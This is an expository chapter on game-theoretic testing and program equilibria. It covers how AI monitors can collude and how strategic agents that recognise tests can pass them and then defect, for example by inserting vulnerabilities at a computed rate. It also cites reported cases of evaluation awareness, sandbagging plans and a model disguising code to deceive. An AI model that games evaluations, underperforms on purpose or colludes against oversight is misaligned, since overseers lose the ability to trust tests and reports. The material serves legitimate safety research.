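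## How much of the opponent's program must be visible for retaliation to work?

So far, we have assumed that a simulation shows Alice exactly what the assistant will do, or at least the exact probability of each action. Real tests can miss a defection. Suppose a simulation detects a defecting assistant with probability r and otherwise shows it cooperating. If Alice simulates with probability p, she retaliates against a defector with probability p × r. This product must meet the deterrence condition, so in the trust game it must be at least 5/6 if walking out is her only response.

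Missed defections therefore raise the required simulation rate in the same way as Bobble's doubts about whether Alice runs her published program. A 10 percent chance of a miss again raises it to about 93 percent, and if r is below 5/6, even simulating every time doesn't deter stealing. At an r of 0.8, an assistant that always steals goes uncaught one time in five and averages 0.2 × 150 = 30, which beats the 25 from honesty. A harsher punishment can make up for a less reliable simulation. With a deposit of 100, p × r has to reach only one half, so a simulation that catches 60 percent of defectors is enough if Alice runs it five times in six.

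False alarms add to the problem. Suppose r is 0.9, the fee is 7, and the simulation also shows one honest assistant in ten defecting. Bobble now loses some deals even with honest assistants, so the required rate rises from 93 to 94 percent. Alice's average payoff falls from 18.5 to 16.0, mostly because she walks out on honest assistants. She also needs her published commitment more, because without it she would dismiss an honest assistant's alarms as errors, as the follower does in Bagwell's model.

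Alice can make up for a weak test by running it twice. If each run catches 60 percent of defectors and the misses are independent, two runs catch 84 percent, just enough to deter theft. But repetition doesn't help if every run misses the same thing. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that others test on a fixed set of inputs. Its owner can change what it does on every other input, and repeating the tests won't reveal the change.

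### Deviations that nobody can see

In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map, which a designer can choose, specifies the belief that each possible opponent produces. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, and with no transparency, it is the same for every opponent.

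A player has undetectable deviations if they can change what their program does without changing the information the opponent's program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that plays that action on that belief and looks the same to the opponent as the original.

If both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria produce exactly the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria. The proof is short.

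1. Suppose Ann's and Ben's programs form an equilibrium in which hers plays a and his plays b.
2. Let x be Ann's best response to b. She could submit a program that plays x on the belief she receives and looks the same to Ben's program as her current one.
3. Ben's program would receive the same input as before, so it would still play b. Ann would get her best possible payoff against b.
4. In an equilibrium she can't gain by switching, so a must already be a best response to b. The same argument applies to Ben, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

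Programs that always play a pure Nash equilibrium form a program equilibrium, as they do with full transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only pure Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

The first half of the proof applies to each player separately, so in the trust game only Bobble, the player tempted to cheat, has to be visible. If Bobble can replace an honest assistant with a thief that looks the same to Alice's program, Alice does not trust the assistant in any pure equilibrium. Alice's deviations can stay hidden, because trusting is already her best response to an honest assistant.

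For all deviations to be undetectable, each group of indistinguishable programs must contain at least one program for every action. So with eight programs and two actions, a map that produces more than four different beliefs exposes some deviations. But exposing some deviations doesn't guarantee cooperation, and the theorem doesn't give a level of transparency at which retaliation starts to work.

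### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues looked for such a level by computing the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose among eight programs. Each payoff is one point lower than usual, so players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

| Program | What it does when it knows its opponent |
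|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
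| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will defect against it |

With full transparency, some equilibria are fully cooperative. In one, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. DefectBot averages 3 × 2/3 = 2 against this mixture, no more than the cooperators get. This matches the deterrence condition, which requires one program in three to retaliate. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

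With partial transparency, a program receives a belief spread over all eight candidates, with more weight on those that resemble the actual opponent. A candidate at distance d from the actual opponent gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/T), so a higher temperature T spreads the belief more evenly. For behavioural signals, distance is the number of opponents, out of eight, against which the two programs act differently. For syntactic signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

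Each program then works out how it would treat every candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called its caution. For example, suppose DupocBot meets a copy of itself, with behavioural signals at a temperature of 1. It assigns a probability of 67 percent to DupocBot and 9 percent each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, with the rest spread over the other candidates. It would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities total 77 percent, so it cooperates with its copy at a caution of 0.7 and defects at 0.8.

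A signal drawn from this belief removes some of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and the transparency level t is the fraction it removes. If eight programs are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. A signal that narrows them down to four removes one bit, so t is 1/3.

The experiment varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and repeated this at several levels of caution. The table shows the lowest t at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

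| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at t = 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at t = 0.48. Programs that require certainty need full transparency.

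Mutual defection is also always an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, where they cycled and mutually cooperated about a fifth of the time.

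### What the thresholds depend on

The thresholds apply to particular signals used in a particular way, so they are a poor guide to how much information retaliation needs in general. A signal could, for example, reveal only whether the opponent is DupocBot. By the same measure, this signal removes 0.54 of the three bits, so t is 0.18. If both players submit DupocBot, each program identifies the other and cooperates. If one player submits anything else, the other's DupocBot is left with seven equally likely candidates, would cooperate with only two of them, and defects. This signal would therefore sustain full cooperation at t = 0.18 even with a caution of 1, where the signals in the experiment had to reveal everything.

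Deviations are still detectable below the thresholds in the table. At every t above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, in which the actual opponent is the most probable candidate. A program that acted only on the most probable candidate would therefore identify every opponent correctly. The programs in the experiment fail to cooperate at low transparency because they weigh all the candidates and cooperate only if the total is large enough.

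The choice of programs also matters. Duclaux and colleagues checked this at full transparency by removing CupodBot and by adding up to four programs. Full cooperation remained an equilibrium each time, but in a set of ten programs, 2.5 percent of the populations failed to reach it. One of the added programs cooperates with every program except DupocBot, the main retaliator, so it rewards DefectBot and lowers DupocBot's payoff. They did not repeat this check at partial transparency, where adding a program would also change the behavioural signals, which compare how programs act against every program in the set.

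The outcomes of DupocBot against DBot and EBot depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. EBot cooperates with DupocBot partly because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which it does because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To prove that EBot will cooperate, DupocBot would therefore have to prove, within its length limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. The results above assume that it doesn't, so DupocBot defects against both.

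If the proof exists, EBot and DupocBot cooperate, while EBot still exploits CooperateBot. Against the mixture of two CooperateBots to one DupocBot, EBot would average 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 2.67, and the mixture would no longer be an equilibrium. Other fully cooperative equilibria survive, and at full transparency 959 of 1,000 populations reached one. But at the higher levels of caution there is no single threshold, because full cooperation is also possible in separate ranges of low transparency.

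Using a belief does not lower a program's payoff in this model. If it did, even slightly, CooperateBot would earn more than DupocBot in a cooperative population, just as unconditional cooperators earn more when computation time lowers payoffs.

### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

Retaliation can work even if each program sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it sees is at or below that threshold and defects otherwise. The difference it sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

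If Ann and Ben both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose Ann lowers hers to 0.9.

- Her program now sees 0.1 plus noise and defects if the total exceeds 0.9, which happens 20 percent of the time.
- Ben's program also sees 0.1 plus noise but defects only if the total exceeds 1, which happens 10 percent of the time.

Defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other player 3. Ann therefore gains 0.2 from her own defections and loses 0.3 from Ben's, which leaves her with 2.9 instead of 3. Ben's program defects half as often as Ann's, though a third as often would be enough to cancel her gain.

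Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem: any outcome that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs can be sustained by some two-valued signal. The signal is 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. A signal that never changes leaves only the equilibria of the original game, consistent with the theorem on undetectable deviations.

A two-valued signal designed around an agreement can enforce an unfair agreement as easily as a fair one. More natural measures of similarity favour equal treatment, because two programs that treat each other differently can't be very similar. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and under a few conditions on the measure, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on.

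These equilibria can be hard to find. Pairs of neural networks trained against each other in a more complex prisoner's dilemma generally learned to defect. When each network was first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation.

### Paying for a better signal

In other models, a player chooses how much to learn about the opponent and pays for it. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player, the spy, can buy noisy information about the other's plans. When each player has two actions, the price determines whether the spy buys information but, barring coincidences in the payoffs, not how much, as with Alice's simulation rate in the trust game. The spy also acts on the information as if it were certain, though it is sometimes wrong.

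*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) models information that may be missing instead of noisy. A player pays an oracle, which either reveals the opponent's actual move or gives no answer, and paying more makes an answer more likely. In the first example, Ann and Ben each name 1 or 2, and if the numbers match, Ben pays Ann that amount. Without the oracle, both name 1 two times in three, and Ann averages 0.67.

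If a payment of x buys an answer with probability √x, Ann pays 0.11 for a one-third chance, and Ben keeps the same odds. If the same payment buys twice the probability, Ann pays 0.06 for a one-half chance, and Ben names 1 seven times in eight to limit his losses. Ann never buys more than a one-half chance, however cheap the oracle becomes, because above that Ben would always name 1 and she would have nothing to learn. By the same reasoning, Alice would buy at most a five-in-six chance of learning what the assistant will do, because above that the assistant would always be honest.

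### Leaks and unread commitments

Even if no one runs a simulation, a player may expect its plans to leak. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that can each cooperate or sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak to the other firm. If a firm believes that the other will sue on learning that it plans to sue, it cooperates as long as the penalty times the probability of a leak exceeds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, a leak probability above 5 percent is enough. Halpern and Pass also remark that two countries might benefit from spying on each other.

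Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments even with strangers. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. A player who believes that the other will detect a change of plan with probability α, and would otherwise cooperate with probability β, should cooperate if α × β × b is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the experiment with eight programs, a player who is sure that the other intends to cooperate needs a detection probability above one third, the same threshold as in the deterrence condition. If β is only 0.8, the threshold rises to 42 percent, because detection makes no difference when the other player would have defected anyway.

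Retaliation in these two models exists only in the players' beliefs. A firm that wrongly expects a leak behaves as well as one that correctly expects it, until it learns from experience that it was wrong. A published program makes such mistakes less likely if the opponent reads it.

*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) studies games in which the leader can't be sure that the follower observes its strategy. The motivating case is airport security, where attackers may or may not have watched the patrols long enough to learn the pattern. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and there is a known probability that the follower sees how likely each action is.

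In their example, the leader has two equally good commitments: playing up with probability 8/9 or playing down with probability 8/9. The leader averages about 9.1 with either one if the follower sees it. If the leader always chose the first, a follower who saw nothing would respond as if to the first. The leader could then gain by switching to the second, which would still average about 9.1 when the follower sees it but about 9.9 when the follower does not.

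Even if the follower sees the commitment 99 percent of the time, in the only equilibrium the leader chooses between the two with equal probability. So a one percent chance that a program goes unread is enough to make its owner choose at random which program to submit.

### When the cooperation is collusion

Visible programs make retaliation possible, but people outside the game may not want the players to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that check one another's work. Some methods for training and supervising AI have one system criticise another or report its misbehaviour. If each system is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means keeping quiet. The cooperative equilibrium then benefits both systems but fails the people relying on them to check each other.

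A designer who wants reports would treat the thresholds in the table as upper limits on transparency. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, t would have to be 0.47 or less. These numbers come from eight simple programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect a similar effect in large language models but did not test any.

The theorem on undetectable deviations suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on those numbers, which is to let each system report the other through a channel that the other can't observe or infer from the reporting system's code. Neither system can then use retaliation to enforce silence, and there is no pure equilibrium in which both keep quiet.

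## Does the simulated agent act in the real game as it did in the simulation?

Alice runs Bobble's assistant in a sandbox to predict what it will do with her savings. The prediction is reliable only under three conditions.

- Bobble later deploys the same program that Alice ran.
- The assistant can't tell the sandbox from reality, or can't act on the difference.
- If the assistant acts at random, either the simulation reproduces the random draw or Alice allows for a different draw in reality.

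Kovařík and colleagues assume all three in their simulation games. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which such assumptions failed. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later firmware update. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them.

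Such failures can occur without anyone planning them. In one experiment, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to keep them from replicating too quickly by checking their replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly only in the episodes that weren't checked.

Pure-strategy simulation predicts the result of the program's random draw in the real game, and mixed-strategy simulation shows the exact probability of each action. An ordinary test run shows only the result of one draw, and the program may draw again in the real game and act differently.

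### Testing an agent that cannot remember the test

An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. If every run starts from the same saved state and the test looks exactly like the real game, the agent can't tell whether it has faced the same choice before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* models tests of AI agents in this way. The tester deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test, and an agent that misbehaves in a test gets 0. In the real game, the agent gets γ for behaving well and a larger amount, β, for misbehaving.

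As an illustration, suppose the tester runs one test with probability s and otherwise deploys the agent untested. Consider an agent whose action is the same in the test and in reality, either because it is deterministic or because the tester reuses its random draw. Good behaviour brings it γ. Bad behaviour brings β without a test and 0 with one, or (1 − s) × β on average. The agent is deterred if

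s ≥ (β − γ)/β.

This is the deterrence condition for a defector who loses nothing beyond the deal itself.

Now suppose the agent makes a fresh draw each time and misbehaves with probability d. A test catches it with probability s × d. Otherwise it reaches the real game, where it averages γ + d × (β − γ). Its payoff is

(1 − s × d) × (γ + d × (β − γ)).

If d is very small, misbehaving gains the agent about d × (β − γ) in the real game and loses it about s × d × γ through tests. It therefore has no reason to start misbehaving if

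s ≥ (β − γ)/γ.

A larger d doesn't help either, because the gain per unit of d only shrinks as d rises.

For γ = 1 and β = 1.5, the required simulation rates are 1/3 for a fixed action and 1/2 for fresh draws. At a rate of 40 percent, an agent with a fixed action would average 0.9 by misbehaving, so it behaves well and gets 1. An agent that draws afresh does best by misbehaving a quarter of the time, averaging 1.0125. Unlike the first agent, it can pass the test with one draw and misbehave in reality with another.

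If the tester always runs n tests, the agent passes them all with probability (1 − d)^n, and the same reasoning gives

n ≥ (β − γ)/γ.

One test is enough when β is 1.5, but nine are needed when β is 10. If the agent's action is fixed, one certain test is enough for any β.

### What fresh draws would cost Alice

In the trust game, γ is 25 and β is 150, so fresh draws make a large difference. If Alice's simulation reproduces the assistant's random draw, she has to simulate five-sixths of the time. If it doesn't, she has to run the assistant five times before every deal. At a fee of 7 per run, that costs 35, more than the 25 she would earn.

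A deposit of K that Alice's program destroys when it catches a defection makes the problem much smaller. The required rate is then (150 − 25)/(25 + K) with fresh draws and (150 − 25)/(150 + K) with a fixed action. The table lists the rates from both formulas.

| Deposit at risk (K) | Simulations needed if the action is fixed | Simulations needed with fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in 6 deals | 5 per deal |
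| 100 | 1 in 2 deals | 1 per deal |
| 475 | 1 in 5 deals | 1 in 4 deals |
| 1,100 | 1 in 10 deals | 1 in 9 deals |

Alice can almost ignore the difference when the deposit is large, because a caught defector loses mostly the deposit. But the difference can determine whether the deal is worthwhile if the deposit is small. With a fee of 40 and a deposit of 100, for example, she can afford to simulate half the time but not every time.

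Alice could avoid the extra runs by recording the random numbers from the simulation and having the assistant reuse them in the actual deal. This works only if she controls the assistant's source of randomness and the actual deal gives the assistant the same inputs.

### Larger testing problems

Real tests usually cover more than one situation. In the benchmark from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, 20 of the 61 decision problems are simulation problems. In these, the tester may run several tests in a row across several scenarios, as when a company tests a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and in bad weather. The agent may also act several times after deployment. It might behave well in one scenario, even after deployment, to preserve its chance to misbehave in another.

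In the simplest example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second test with the same probability. The agent's best strategy works out to behaving well about 55 percent of the time. It then reaches the real game 48 percent of the time and averages 2.4, compared with 1 if it always behaved well. This amount of testing is therefore far from enough to deter it from behaving badly.

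Larger problems need a computer. Each problem is a tree of possible events, and the trees for the 20 simulation problems have between 245 and about four million nodes. The commercial solver Gurobi, which guarantees the best strategy if it finishes within the time limit, solved eight of them. The largest problem it solved had about 66,000 nodes and took an hour and a half.

Faster methods improve a strategy step by step until no small change would help. Gradient descent moves the strategy's probabilities a little in the direction that raises the payoff. Regret matching gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far. Both finished on all 20 simulation problems. On the largest problem, the quickest version of regret matching took seven minutes and gradient descent took 45.

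These methods can stop at a strategy far from the best one, but on all eight problems that Gurobi solved, they found a strategy as good as Gurobi's. A tester who knew an agent's payoffs could therefore estimate how the agent would respond to a testing plan before using it, but nobody knows those payoffs precisely for a real AI system.

### A coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests

In their 2025 paper, Kovařík and colleagues use an evaluation game to examine arguments that a system is safe because it passed its tests. In the game, a coding assistant can defect by writing code with a security vulnerability. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no defection, deploys it for 10,000 tasks. The company initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned.

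If a misaligned assistant defected on a fixed 1 percent of tasks, it would almost never pass. An assistant that passed would then have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

A strategic assistant would take the tests into account when choosing its defection rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real tasks, values each vulnerability it introduces after deployment, and gets nothing from writing secure code. It then does best by defecting on about one task in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37 percent chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it introduces ten vulnerabilities on average. By Bayes' rule, passing lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50 to 27 percent.

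With 2,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would defect half as often, introducing five vulnerabilities instead of ten, but it would still pass 37 percent of the time. The result also depends heavily on what the assistant gets from good behaviour. If secure code is worth even a thousandth as much to it as vulnerable code, the formula for n tests implies that 1,000 tests are enough to make it write secure code every time.

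Tests can catch misaligned agents and restrain those they miss. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these effects screening and discipline. They show that a tester who can commit to a testing plan can screen or discipline agents as thoroughly as it likes by running enough tests. A tester who can't commit can still screen agents, but only if they have imperfect recall.

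The tester also has to recognise misbehaviour. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can pretend to comply while doing whatever best serves its goals, with no risk of detection. A misaligned assistant would then never truly comply, however many tests the company ran. The threat of retaliation can't deter misbehaviour that nobody can observe, as with the undetectable deviations in open-source games.

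### When the agent can sometimes tell

An agent can defeat testing without recognising every test. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that occasionally sees conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test or a real task, and otherwise sees nothing informative. Its best strategy depends on whether that evidence tends to appear in tests or in real tasks.

If the agent can sometimes recognise real tasks, it can misbehave only when it is certain that a task is real. It then never fails a test, so running more tests doesn't help. If it can sometimes recognise tests instead, it behaves well in those and risks misbehaving when it sees no sign of a test. It can still fail the tests it doesn't recognise, so running more may help.

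The table applies this to the coding assistant with 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks. The first and last rows follow the published cases, and the middle rows are illustrations.

| What the assistant recognises | Chance of passing | Average vulnerabilities if deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 |
| Nine in ten tests | 37% | 100 |
| One in 1,000 real tasks | 100% | 10 |
| One in 20 real tasks | 100% | 500 |
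| Every test and every real task | 100% | 10,000 |

When the assistant recognises nine tests in ten, only about 100 of the 1,000 tests restrain it, so it can defect ten times as often. Recognising one real task in 1,000 doesn't let it do more damage than recognising nothing, but it can do that damage without risking a failed test.

An agent might also look for evidence that it is in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues consider the possibility that a capable agent could always detect a simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment.

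### What AI laboratories report

Current frontier models often recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. According to the news publication Transformer, Astra expressed evaluation awareness in its written reasoning much more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did.

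A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is an imperfect measure of test awareness. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measured awareness that the model did not express. More remarks about testing don't necessarily mean more awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that report, says that Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and different wording, not to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

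A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in reality. OpenAI therefore distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Only oversight gaming stops the test from showing how the model would act in the real game.

In an example from the 2025 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Its answers are poor evidence of what it would have done without that suspicion.

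Building tests from real work can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside users bring different tasks.

In a more artificial test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an illegitimate shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A perfect score is even weaker evidence when the agent might have recognised the test.

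### Do programs written by language models check their opponents?

Retaliation based on simulation also requires programs that look at their opponents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* examined programs that the language model Kimi K2 wrote for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and for a two-player game of collecting coins on a grid. The model rewrote its program in each of ten stages, after seeing the opponent's code from the previous stage. While running, each program could also read the opponent's current code.

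The programs used that code most in the first stage. After that, they used it much less and relied more on what the opponent had done. The model itself kept responding to its opponent between stages. Another language model classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. Most of the adaptation therefore happened after a game, as it does in ordinary repeated games.

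Language models can write programs that examine code when asked to. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was told to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact text match. Its programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten runs, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both players had just cooperated. Tit for tat would also cooperate in all of those cases, so the second figure doesn't show that the programs relied on reading code.

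The models could also predict behaviour from code fairly well. They were shown programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 239 in all, and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 percent when all the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models would probably do better.

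Programs that act at random were significantly harder to predict. The scoring may explain part of this difficulty, because the correct answer came from running each program, and a random program might have acted differently in another run.

Simulation of an opponent was rare enough to merit a case study. In the coin game, a model instructed to deceive where useful wrote a program that tried each possible move, worked out the opponent's reply, and chose the move with the best immediate result. The model planned to disguise this as a simple rule so that the opponent would not notice the simulation when reading the code. But the program used a copy of the rule that the opponent had followed in the previous stage instead of running the opponent's current code, so its predictions would be wrong if the opponent had since changed that rule.
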